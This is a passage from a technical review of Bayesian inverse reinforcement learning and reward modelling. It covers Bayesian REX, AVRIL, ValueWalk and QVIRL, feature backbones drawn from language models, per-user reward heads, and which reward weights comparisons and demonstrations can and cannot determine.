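| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations preferred to random trajectories | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random trajectories | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Classical, the random trajectories as demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

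With two optimal demonstrations, the artificial comparisons work almost as well as planning. With 30, they leave a shortfall of 0.034, against 0.006 for the classical method, and the last ten demonstrations bring no improvement. This is probably because an optimal trajectory beats a random one under a great many reward functions, so the model could already predict most of the extra comparisons. The classical likelihood compares the expert's action with the best plan available after each alternative action. Some of those plans are nearly as good as the expert's, and these close comparisons separate similar weight vectors.

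Two ranked trajectories give one comparison, which can rule out at most half of the directions of w, whereas an optimal demonstration contains up to 20 choices, each at least as good as any other the expert could have made at that point. But 30 ranked trajectories give 435 comparisons, and with these Bayesian REX does as well as the classical method does with 30 optimal demonstrations, even though none of its trajectories come from a competent player.

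The classical method cannot use such trajectories, and adding more hardly helps. At β = 50 it treats every random move as nearly optimal, which makes the data misleading. Brown and colleagues also tried a variant that accepts trajectories labelled good or bad. Its lowest shortfall was 0.843, when they labelled the top 10% of 20 ranked trajectories good and the bottom 10% bad. Bayesian REX used the whole ranking and had a shortfall of 0.006. The labels discard most of the ranking, and the best of 20 random walks may still be a poor demonstration.

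These worlds suit rankings well because both methods were given the four features, and 435 comparisons are plenty for fitting four weights, though not for the 64 weights in the Atari experiments. When there are a few good demonstrations but no ranking, the classical likelihood extracts more information from them, so a way to calculate it with less compute would be valuable.

### Inferring the values first

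Getting from rewards to Q* takes planning, but getting back takes one step. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states it leads to, gives the reward directly:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′. For example, when x = 2, staying in the library has a Q-value of 20, so its reward is 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. Each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q*, and vice versa. A program can therefore search over Q-values, compute the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from them, and derive the rewards only to evaluate the prior.

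Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this relation in a method called AVRIL. It is a form of variational inference, which picks the member of a convenient family of distributions that lies closest to the posterior. AVRIL trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and the other outputs a Q-value. The training objective has three terms:

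1. The Q-values should make the expert's actions probable.
2. The reward distribution should stay close to the prior.
3. The rewards implied by the Q-values should be probable under the reward distribution.

*X-KD* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate other models, explains why the last term is needed. The likelihood depends only on the Q-values, so without this term the expert's behaviour would not influence the reward distribution. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes a further difficulty: the reward keeps changing while the Q-network is learning from it.

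AVRIL ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes the distribution too narrow. How narrow depends on λ, the weight of the third term. In a nine-square world, Bajgar and colleagues found that at λ = 0.2 the reward's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where accurate sampling gave between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5 it was near zero in every square, and at λ = 0.1 the distribution was essentially the prior. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found AVRIL's uncertainty unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request. Both criticisms come from researchers developing rival methods, but others can easily check the effect of λ.

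ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, samples the Q-values with MCMC instead. In a world with a finite number of states, each step runs as follows:

1. Propose a vector Q with one value for every state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state under Q, and use the known transition probabilities to build a matrix P̄ of the chances of moving from one state-action pair to the next.
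3. Compute the rewards as R = (I − γP̄)Q.
4. Compute the likelihood from Q and the prior from R, and multiply the two by the determinant of I − γP̄.
5. Accept or reject Q and R together.

The determinant corrects for how the change from rewards to values stretches or shrinks volumes. It changes only when the best policy changes, and Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference. Because none of these steps requires planning, the program can also compute the slope of the posterior. ValueWalk uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows it to propose distant but still probable points.

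### A distribution over Q-values

Sampling remains slow in large problems. Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces sampling with variational inference but keeps a full distribution over the Q-values. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector, and pairs with similar vectors have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. The demonstrations may therefore determine the differences between those Q-values well but leave their common level uncertain.

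The Q-values are jointly Gaussian, but the Bellman equation takes a maximum over them, which is not Gaussian. QVIRL takes the maximum over two actions at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance. The rewards are then Gaussian too, so their distance from a Gaussian prior is easy to compute.

The likelihood also needs an approximation, because it has to average the choice probabilities over the uncertain Q-values. With two actions whose values differ by Δ on average, with standard deviation s, the chance of choosing the first is about

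σ(βΔ / √(1 + 3β²s²/π²))

where σ is the logistic function. If β = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the chance is 0.73 when s is zero and 0.68 when s is 3. Uncertainty about the values makes the predicted choice less certain.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the result on 100 random 8 by 8 grid worlds, with a separate random reward in each square and five demonstrations of up to five steps. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference, and chose AVRIL's λ on ten additional worlds to bring AVRIL as close to that reference as possible.

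| Method | Distance from the reference posterior | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return (random policy 0, optimal policy 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52% | −22.2 |

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's miss it almost half the time. All the methods had the advantage of being given the expert's true β. When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL a wrong β, a value that was too low generally did less harm than one that was too high.

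With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, QVIRL captured uncertainty better than IQ-Learn, which produces a single estimate, but did not score higher. QVIRL averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. It predicted the expert's moves in unseen games much better, with a log-likelihood of −2.09 against −12.43 in Pong and −5.19 against −8.99 in Space Invaders. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

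Nobody has checked the width of the posterior in the Atari games against a reference. Outside small worlds, QVIRL also needs a hand-set coefficient to balance the prior against the demonstrations. Bayes' rule sets this balance in the gridworld tests, so those tests cannot show whether the Atari intervals are equally accurate.

None of these methods gains much from a linear head. ValueWalk needs as many free rewards as free values, and a head with k weights has far fewer, so almost every Q-vector the sampler could propose would imply a reward that no choice of w reproduces. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues used ValueWalk when every state had its own random reward, but went back to PolicyWalk, which requires repeated planning, when the rewards had a structure.

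QVIRL could use a linear head as its prior. If the weights are Gaussian with variance 1/λ (the λ of the Laplace approximation), the rewards of two states have covariance φ(s)·φ(s′)/λ, and QVIRL accepts any Gaussian prior whose covariance matrix it can invert. With more than k states this matrix has no inverse, so one would have to add independent noise to each reward, making the reward only approximately linear. Bajgar and colleagues used other covariances, based on state measurements or on patches of the screen. Their Atari network also learns its features during inference, whereas a linear head needs features trained beforehand.

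## Where do the frozen features come from, and how much does the choice matter?

A linear reward head can only use information that its frozen features contain. The results of Bayesian REX therefore depend on how Brown and colleagues train the backbone, which they do using only twelve ranked recordings of games. Other methods take their features from language models, pretrained reward models, the judgements of many people, or a person who teaches the features one at a time.

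### How Bayesian REX trains its features

Brown and colleagues shrink each frame of an Atari game to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stack four successive frames so the input shows motion. Four convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns, turn the stack into 784 numbers, and two further layers reduce these to 128 and then to the 64 features. The researchers mask the score, the number of lives and other parts of the screen that would reveal the score.

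Five tasks shape the features at once. Each task has its own small network on top of the features, and training minimises a weighted sum of the five errors.

| Task | What the network predicts | What this encourages the features to encode | Layers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two successive states | The player's own movement | 1 |
| Forward dynamics | The next features, from the current features and the action | Short-term changes in the surroundings | 1, applied five times |
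| Temporal distance | The number of steps between two states of the same game | Long-term progress | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder | The original four frames | Everything visible | 6 |
| Ranking | Which of two clips comes from the better game | Whatever separates good play from bad | 1 |

The tasks also compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a backbone that gave every state the same features would make forward dynamics trivial but fail at the other four tasks.

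Four of the tasks use a single layer on top of the features because the reward head will also have only one. A linear head could not recover a car's position from features that encode it nonlinearly, though a deep network might. When a task has only one such layer, training has to encode the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

With one layer, the network can predict the temporal distance between two states only by adding a weighted sum of the earlier state's features to a weighted sum of the later state's. This distance is t′ − t, so the prediction is accurate only if some weighted sum of the features tracks the step number t. A linear reward head can then use that sum to reward the passing of time, whether or not the player achieves anything.

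Brown and colleagues found something like this when they plotted the features. In Breakout, many features reverse as the game goes on and so measure elapsed time, though breaking a brick also often produces a small spike. In the racing game Enduro, some features rise when the player overtakes a car and others fall when a car overtakes the player, the two events that the game scores. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstructed frames show the enemy ships but seem to leave out the player's own.

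### What each kind of task contributes

Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure with the ranking task alone and with the other four tasks alone. Those four are self-supervised, meaning that their correct answers come from the recordings rather than from a person. For each set of features, they trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and one on the single most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, reward). The table gives both policies' scores, with the lower one first.

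| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking only | Self-supervised only | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 and 4,276 | 144 and 180 | 5,505 and 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 and 410 | 360 and 367 | 391 and 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 and 479 | 0 and 0 | 135 and 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 671 and 675 | 674 and 683 | 606 and 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,396 and 1,482 | 391 and 396 | 961 and 1,119 |

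Without the ranking task, the policies score zero in Enduro, and in Beam Rider they do worse than the average demonstration, which scored 686. This makes sense, because predicting actions and frames doesn't specifically train the network to encode what earns points. The ranking task matters little in Breakout and Seaquest. Better players last longer in both games, so rewarding survival time may be almost enough there, whereas in Enduro a player who does nothing lasts as long as a weak one. But survival time can't be the whole explanation, because better players also last longer in Beam Rider, where the ranking task does matter.

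The self-supervised tasks add less to the ranking task than one might expect. By the better of the two scores, all five tasks together beat ranking alone in three of the five games. The gain is large in Beam Rider, modest in Seaquest, and 8 points in Enduro, where a single policy's score varies by about 90 points between episodes. In Space Invaders, ranking alone scores about a third higher. Each figure is an average over 30 episodes, apparently by a policy from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

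Results also depend on whether the policy optimises the mean or the MAP reward, but the paper labels the two inconsistently. With features from all five tasks, the main results give a score of 488 in Enduro for the mean reward and 135 for the MAP reward, while the ablation swaps these labels, as it does for every game. A separate evaluation in the appendix gives 497 for the mean and 134 for the MAP reward, so the labels in the main results are probably right. If so, the MAP reward does worse with all five tasks than with ranking alone in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and the extra tasks are useful mainly with the posterior mean. One possible reason is that they add features unrelated to the score. The comparisons barely constrain the weights of such features, so a single sample may give them large arbitrary values, which averaging over many samples would cancel.

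### Using the same twelve games twice

The twelve games that train the backbone also supply the 66 comparisons in the likelihood. The posterior treats the features as known, although they came from the same data, and another training run or another dozen games would have produced different ones. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out:

Var(r(s) | D) = E_φ[Var(r(s) | φ, D)] + Var_φ(E[r(s) | φ, D])

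The expectation is the uncertainty that remains once the features are fixed, and Bayesian REX estimates it from one backbone. The final term is the variation between backbones that are consistent with the data. Bayesian REX omits this term, so its posterior is probably too narrow.

Reusing the ranking can also make the posterior for one backbone too confident. Suppose a person ranks four games and a program has a hundred candidate features, none of them related to the reward. There are 24 ways to order four games, so about four of the hundred features will match the ranking by chance. If the program keeps one of these and applies Bayes' rule to the same ranking, the feature predicts all six comparisons correctly, and the posterior gives a high probability that its weight is positive. On new comparisons, the feature would be right only half the time.

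Training a network amounts to a search through far more than a hundred candidates. Brown and colleagues recognise that features trained on the ranking alone may overfit, so they added the self-supervised tasks. Those tasks use the frames and actions but not the ranking, so training on them does not count anyone's judgements twice, but the features remain uncertain. A good fit to the ranking does not show that the features are good, because with 64 features and only twelve games, some w will reproduce almost any ranking even if the features are random.

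One remedy is to train the ranking task on some of the games and keep the rest for the likelihood, but keeping six games would leave only 15 of the 66 comparisons. Giving the self-supervised tasks more unranked play would sacrifice fewer comparisons. Brown and colleagues suggest using exploratory games for this, and they list good pretraining among the assumptions their safety bounds depend on.

### Features from language models

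A language model provides features that someone else has already trained, usually on far more data. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which can serve as φ. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) proposes storing these hidden states and training small reward models on them. The model computes them anyway while it writes a response, so using them as features adds no computation. Fine-tuning a model with two billion parameters on 10,000 examples, by comparison, takes about two hours on one graphics processor, the paper estimates.

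A linear head can extract a good deal of information about quality from hidden states. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a linear head to the last token's hidden state in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge answers to science questions. It measures the head's performance by macro-F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge.

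| Head and features | Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 50 | 0.767 |
| Linear, last token | 100 | 0.805 |
| Linear, last token | 1,000 | 0.834 |
| Small neural network, last token | 1,000 | 0.834 to 0.840 |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1,000 | 0.761 |

A non-linear head barely improves performance here. Averaging features over the tokens hurts performance more than cutting the training set from 1,000 questions to 50. This matters for applying Bayesian REX directly to text, because the nearest equivalent of its feature counts is a sum over tokens.

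Such sums can still work. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo and Yang, 2025) scores responses token by token using only linear layers. It reports better results than conventional reward models at choosing the best of several responses, with less than 0.005% of the parameters. The relevant information may even be concentrated in a small part of the hidden state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to predict, partway through an answer, the reward the finished answer will earn, and finds that a small subset of the hidden state's coordinates encodes this expectation.

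The features can also come from a network already trained as a reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual design is a language model with a small linear head applied to the hidden state of the last token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, relies on this linear head too. One can therefore discard the trained head, freeze the rest of the network and infer a new w. Training has already pushed these features towards a form in which a weighted sum predicts preferences, as the ranking task does in Bayesian REX.

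Tuning a backbone on preferences usually helps, and *DiT-Reward* (2026) measures the gain for images. It predicts which of two pictures people prefer, using features from a frozen image generator and a nonlinear head with about ten million parameters. Training the whole generator as well raises accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points on four benchmarks, so a larger head evidently cannot make up for everything that a frozen backbone lacks.

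However, benchmark accuracy may not be the right way to choose between sets of features. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains linear heads on frozen models of images and text, using pairs in which one caption has been altered. The layer that supplies the features and the training pairs determine what the head learns to detect, and heads with similar benchmark scores can be good at detecting different things. Retraining on a captioning model's own verified outputs made the head better at picking that model's best captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

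### Features from many people, weights for each person

An ordinary reward model averages over everyone who supplied comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, keep the features common to everyone but give each person h a separate head:

r_h(x,y) = w_h·φ(x,y)

Here x is a prompt and y is a response. The method has two stages:

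1. Take a language model (Gemma, with two billion parameters) and replace its final layer with d outputs, which are the features. Train the whole network together with a weight vector for each rater.
2. Freeze the features. For a new person, collect a few comparisons and fit only w_h. This is ordinary logistic regression.

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues invented users who like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 different users. The network learned its features from about 61,000 pairs of responses ranked by other invented users, without being given the 13 properties. With 32 features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their preferences.

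They also refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, for each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Both methods used a linear head and the same ten comparisons, so the difference must come from the features. If half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, adverbs have no effect on the average preference, so training an ordinary reward model doesn't encourage it to encode them. A new head can't recover that information if the features lack it.

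More flexible alternatives did not help. Small non-linear networks with user-specific inputs performed poorly, probably because ten comparisons are too few to fit them. Two large language models from 2024, given the ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

The invented users suit the method because their preferences are exactly linear and they never make mistakes. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for users and held out one at a time. With 50 comparisons, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Each reward model reflects a group's average opinion, so the test does not show how well the method works for individuals.

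The same paper gives a theoretical bound on the error that depends on how comparisons are divided among raters. If the number of raters is fixed, part of the bound remains no matter how many comparisons each one makes. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. This is impractical because a single comparison provides very little information about a rater's 32 weights, but the result does favour using many raters over asking a few to make many comparisons each.

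Barreto and colleagues fit a single w_h for each person, but the method would combine naturally with Bayesian inference. Ten comparisons can provide information about at most ten of the 32 directions, so a posterior would show how much remains unknown about a new user. The original raters' weights would supply a prior, such as a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

### Features that people teach directly

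Robotics researchers have tried asking people to teach the features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends a method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) for robots whose list of features is incomplete. When the known features can't explain a person's correction, the robot asks for feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. The feature should fall at every step of the trace, so a trace of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs for training a small network. That network becomes a new entry in φ, and the robot then learns that entry's weight from demonstrations or corrections.

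Bobu and colleagues argue that a demonstration has too many possible explanations to be a good way to teach a feature. Someone who keeps a cup away from a laptop may also happen to hold the cup upright. In their experiments with a robot arm, teaching the features separately produced rewards that generalised better than those of a deep network trained on the raw state. When people taught every feature from scratch, the advantage held most of the time but was less clear with novices, who taught the features in a simulator.

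This approach requires someone who can name what is missing and demonstrate it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) avoids this requirement by learning additional non-linear features and the linear weights together from ordinary comparisons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which item they prefer and also which value of a single feature they prefer. According to the paper, this can fail because a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour in themselves. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) removes the need for predefined features, on the grounds that users should not have to engineer them for each new task.

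Features with names have an advantage that the 64 numbers of Bayesian REX lack, which is that a robot can talk about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, begin with a linear reward on named features and an MCMC posterior from ten demonstrations, and fit a Gaussian to the samples. They then sort the features into three groups and edit the Gaussian before using it as the prior for further questions:

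- For features that the person demonstrated carefully, they keep the mean and covariance.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, they make the prior flat.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant to the task, they concentrate the weights near zero.

The robot then picks pairs of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs now tend to differ in the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features to attend to, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a bystander. In simulation, the edited prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people followed the instruction exactly, as the likelihood assumes, but real people may not. In a user study, both the edited prior and the explanations still significantly improved the inferred reward.

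## How much can the data determine about the reward weights?

With the features frozen, only the reward weights w need to be inferred, but comparisons may still not determine them. Some changes to w leave every predicted preference the same, so the person's answers can't distinguish between the weights before and after the change. In those directions the posterior reflects the prior, and running the sampler longer won't change that.

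### Why 66 comparisons cover at most 11 directions

The preference likelihood depends on w only through the products w·(Φ_j − Φ_i). If a vector v is orthogonal to every difference Φ_j − Φ_i, then w and w + v predict the same probability for every comparison, so no set of answers can distinguish between them.

With m trajectories, every difference is a combination of the m − 1 differences from the first trajectory, because

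Φ_j − Φ_i = (Φ_j − Φ₁) − (Φ_i − Φ₁)

The twelve games of Brown and colleagues form 66 pairs, but at most 11 of the differences between them are independent. Since w has 64 dimensions, at least 53 directions are orthogonal to all of these differences. Under a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction, the posterior in those 53 directions equals the prior. Under the unit-length constraint, the comparisons affect how much of w's length lies in the 53 directions together, but they don't favour any one of the 53 over another.

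Asking a second person to rank the same games would make the estimate of w more precise in the 11 directions but would not add a twelfth. Adding a direction requires new trajectories, and each one adds at most one when a person compares it with the old ones. Covering all 64 directions this way takes at least 65 trajectories. Cutting the recorded games into shorter clips also gives new feature counts, but someone has to judge the clips.

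A data set with tens of thousands of response pairs can have more than enough feature differences for a head with 512 weights. But people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the difference.

Counting the independent differences also reveals only whether the data contain any information about a direction, not how much. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and 66 comparisons all have differences of 0.1 along some direction. Each comparison adds at most 0.1²/4 to the curvature in that direction, so together they reduce the standard deviation by at most about 7%.

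### A feature that never varied

Suppose the three trajectories of the earlier example also have a third feature that totals 5 in each. Their feature counts are now (1, 1, 5), (2, 3, 5) and (4, 2, 5), so the third entry of every difference between them is zero. The Laplace approximation gives the same weights for the first two features as before, while the third weight keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Now consider a new policy with feature counts (4, 2, 50).

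| Quantity | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Return of trajectory 2 | 2.42 | 5.57 |
| Return of trajectory 3 | 3.76 | 5.77 |
| Trajectory 3 minus trajectory 2 | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| Return of the new policy | 3.76 | 50.1 |
| New policy minus trajectory 3 | 0 | 45 |

The new policy matches trajectory 3 on the first two features, so their returns differ by 45 times the third weight, about which the data provide no evidence. The posterior should therefore be uncertain about this difference, but the prior determines how uncertain. Doubling the prior standard deviation of the third weight would double the standard deviation of the difference from 45 to 90. A feature that counts steps would behave like this if all the recordings were equally long and the policy lasted ten times longer. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem in Beam Rider with a policy that does nothing and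 survives far longer than the others they tested.

Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider every reward compatible with the feedback and choose the decision whose largest possible loss under those rewards is smallest. That worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that use. In the example, the third weight has no effect on the choice between trajectories 2 and 3. But if we know only that this weight lies between −1 and 1, then in choosing between trajectory 3 and the new policy, either choice could lead to a loss of up to 45. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they have no probability distribution over rewards. A Bayesian has one, but in this direction it is only the prior, so the worst case is still a useful check.

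### Constants and scale

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return of a trajectory with T steps. The constant cancels from a comparison only if both trajectories are equally long. If one lasts 100 steps and the other 110, a constant of 0.1 changes the difference in returns by 1, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% preference for the longer one when β = 1. Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths therefore contain information about the constant. For a reward model that gives each response a single score, the constant always cancels.

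The scale of w is harder to determine because the likelihood contains only the product βw, so doubling w and halving β leaves it unchanged. Brown and colleagues set both β and the length of w to 1, which also fixes how often people make mistakes under the model. With a unit-length w, the returns of two trajectories can differ by at most the length of the difference between their feature counts. Trajectories 2 and 3 of the original two-feature example differ by (2, −1), which has length √5. The modeled probability of a preference between them therefore can't exceed about 0.90, even if a person expresses that preference a hundred times in a row.

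Long games have the opposite problem. In Beam Rider, the posterior mean returns of the weakest and strongest of four test policies were 17.1 and 57.6. Under the model with β = 1, a judge would misorder two trajectories with these returns less than once in 10¹⁷ comparisons. The corresponding returns in Breakout were 1.5 and 13.9, which imply about four mistakes per million comparisons. The judge's assumed reliability depends on the length of the games and the scale of the backbone's features.

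Mistakes in comparisons can help determine the scale of the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can provide more information than error-free ones. If people prefer one clip to another 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1/β, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, by about 3/β. With a known β and unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, these differences determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the returns, which stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

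The theorem requires many judgements of each pair, with mistakes that follow the logistic formula exactly. Bayesian REX uses a single consistent ranking, so it has no mistakes from which to estimate the scale of the weights. Without the unit-length constraint, lengthening any w that reproduces the ranking would increase its likelihood, and only the prior would limit its length.

### The rule about the worst demonstration

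The prior in Bayesian REX requires w·Φ₁ ≥ 0, so the lowest-ranked trajectory never has a negative return. Brown and colleagues introduced this constraint to make the inferred rewards suitable for training a policy. They argue that it only shifts the range of returns, because the ranking likelihood is "invariant to affine transformations of the rewards", which multiply the rewards by a positive number and add a constant.

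That claim is too strong. In the original example, doubling w = (0.8, 0.6) raises the likelihood of the three comparisons from 0.61 to 0.86, and adding a constant changes the likelihood whenever the trajectories differ in length. The rule would be harmless if all trajectories were equally long, some weighted sum of the features were the same in every state, and w could have any norm. Adding a constant could then satisfy the rule without changing anything else. If w must have unit norm, a larger constant leaves less of that norm for the other weights.

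In general, the rule adds information. It excludes half of all directions, and Φ₁ is usually not a combination of the 11 differences, so the number of directions that neither the ranking nor the rule affects falls from at least 53 to at least 52. The extra direction is important because Φ₁ is the number of steps in the worst game multiplied by that game's average features. The rule therefore favours weights that give a typical state a positive reward, so surviving longer increases the total reward.

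The three-feature example shows how strong this effect can be. Before any comparisons, with every unit-length w equally likely, the policy with feature counts (4, 2, 50) has an expected return of 0 and a 5th percentile of −45. Requiring w·(1, 1, 5) ≥ 0 raises these to about 25 and −1, so the policy looks good and almost free of risk without any comparison data.

### Why rescaling a feature changes the posterior

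A Gaussian prior on w is also a prior on the reward function itself. If each weight has mean 0 and variance 1/λ, independently of the others, the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian, because each is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian numbers. The covariance of two rewards is

E[r(s)r(s′)] = φ(s)′ E[ww′] φ(s′) = φ(s)·φ(s′)/λ

A distribution over functions with this joint Gaussian property is called a Gaussian process, and the formula for its covariance is its kernel. A linear head with a Gaussian prior is a Gaussian process with kernel φ(s)·φ(s′)/λ. Under this prior, states with similar features, as measured by the dot product, are likely to have similar rewards. If the dot product is zero, learning the reward of one state gives no information about the other.

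The kernel depends on how the backbone expresses its features. If we replace φ(s) with Aφ(s), where A is an invertible matrix, the head can still represent the same reward functions, since a change in w can undo A. But the kernel becomes φ(s)′A′Aφ(s′)/λ, so the prior changes unless A′A is the identity. For example, multiplying one feature by 10 multiplies its contribution to the prior variance of the reward by 100.

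A pure rotation preserves dot products, so it leaves both this Gaussian prior and a uniform prior on unit-length vectors unchanged. It does change priors that treat the weights one by one, such as a Laplace prior, which favours weights near zero. It also changes the constraint in Brown and Niekum's earlier method, which requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the third feature in the three-feature example is measured in hundreds, so it totals 0.05 in each trajectory and 0.5 under the new policy. The answers to the comparisons and the set of possible reward functions do not change. But with the same Gaussian prior on the weights, the standard deviation of the policy's return falls from 50.1 to 2.9, and its 5th percentile rises from −79 to −1. More comparisons of the same trajectories could not correct for the choice of units, because they contain no information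 about the third weight.

One remedy is to rescale the features so that each has variance 1 over some reference set of states. Whitening also removes the correlations between features, which makes the kernel the same for every invertible A. But it magnifies any combination of features that hardly varies in the reference set, including noise. The choice of reference set also becomes part of the prior.

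### Two uncertain rewards can have a well-known difference

In the earlier table, the returns of trajectories 2 and 3 have standard deviations of 5.57 and 5.77, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 1.55. Most of the uncertainty is in the third weight, which affects both returns equally. For two items y and y′ with separate standard deviations u(y) and u(y′), the variance of the difference is

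u(y)² + u(y′)² − 2Cov(r(y), r(y′))

and the covariance removes what the two rewards share. The preference likelihood also depends only on the difference, so this is the uncertainty that matters for predicting which item a person will prefer.

*RewardUQ* instead builds its preference bounds from a separate reward interval for each response. It computes the highest plausible preference probability from the upper reward of one response and the lower reward of the other. This adds the two standard deviations and ignores the covariance. For trajectories 3 and 2, with intervals of one standard deviation, the expected difference of 1.34 becomes 1.34 ± 11.3, so the probability of preferring trajectory 3 could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Using the standard deviation of the difference gives 1.34 ± 1.55, so the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.95.

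The sum of the separate standard deviations is never smaller than the standard deviation of the difference, so these bounds are conservative. *RewardUQ* can narrow them with its adjustable factor, but the right correction varies from pair to pair. It also counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap, so a preference that the data determine well can fail the test. With a linear head, it is better to apply the Laplace formula for the standard deviation to φ(y) − φ(y′) than to each response separately, and it takes no more work.

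### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function g that gives each state a number, called its potential, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γg(s′) − g(s)

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the potentials cancel over a whole trajectory, leaving only −g(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers Q* by g(s) for every action in a state s, which leaves the Boltzmann choice probabilities unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues show that even a Boltzmann expert's complete policy leaves shaping undetermined, along with any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps the average the same. Skalse and Abate (2024)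 note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping does not change any policy's expected return if the average potential of the starting state is zero.

If the passage in the building example has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, entering the passage from the hall adds 4.5 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 5. Discounted to the hall, that loss is also 4.5, so turning right is worth exactly as much as before. No number of demonstrations could show whether the person enjoys entering the passage and dislikes leaving it. Comparisons of complete trajectories can't show it either, at least if the trajectories all begin in the hall. Comparisons of shorter clips can show it, because a clip that ends in the passage includes the gain without the loss.

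A linear head on states mostly excludes shaping, because w·φ(s) depends only on the current state. It gives the same reward for moving from the hall to the passage as for moving from the hall to the lounge. But this restriction is assumed, not learned from the demonstrations. If the person enjoys entering the passage, the fitted weights must account for the behaviour in some other way.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the building stays the same. But suppose an observer records the shaped reward for turning right in the hall as 4.5, and someone then locks the passage door, so that turning right leaves the person in the hall. An agent trained on the recorded reward would keep turning right forever, because that gives a return of 4.5 × 10 = 45, while going to the lounge gives only 9.

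### What several experts or environments add

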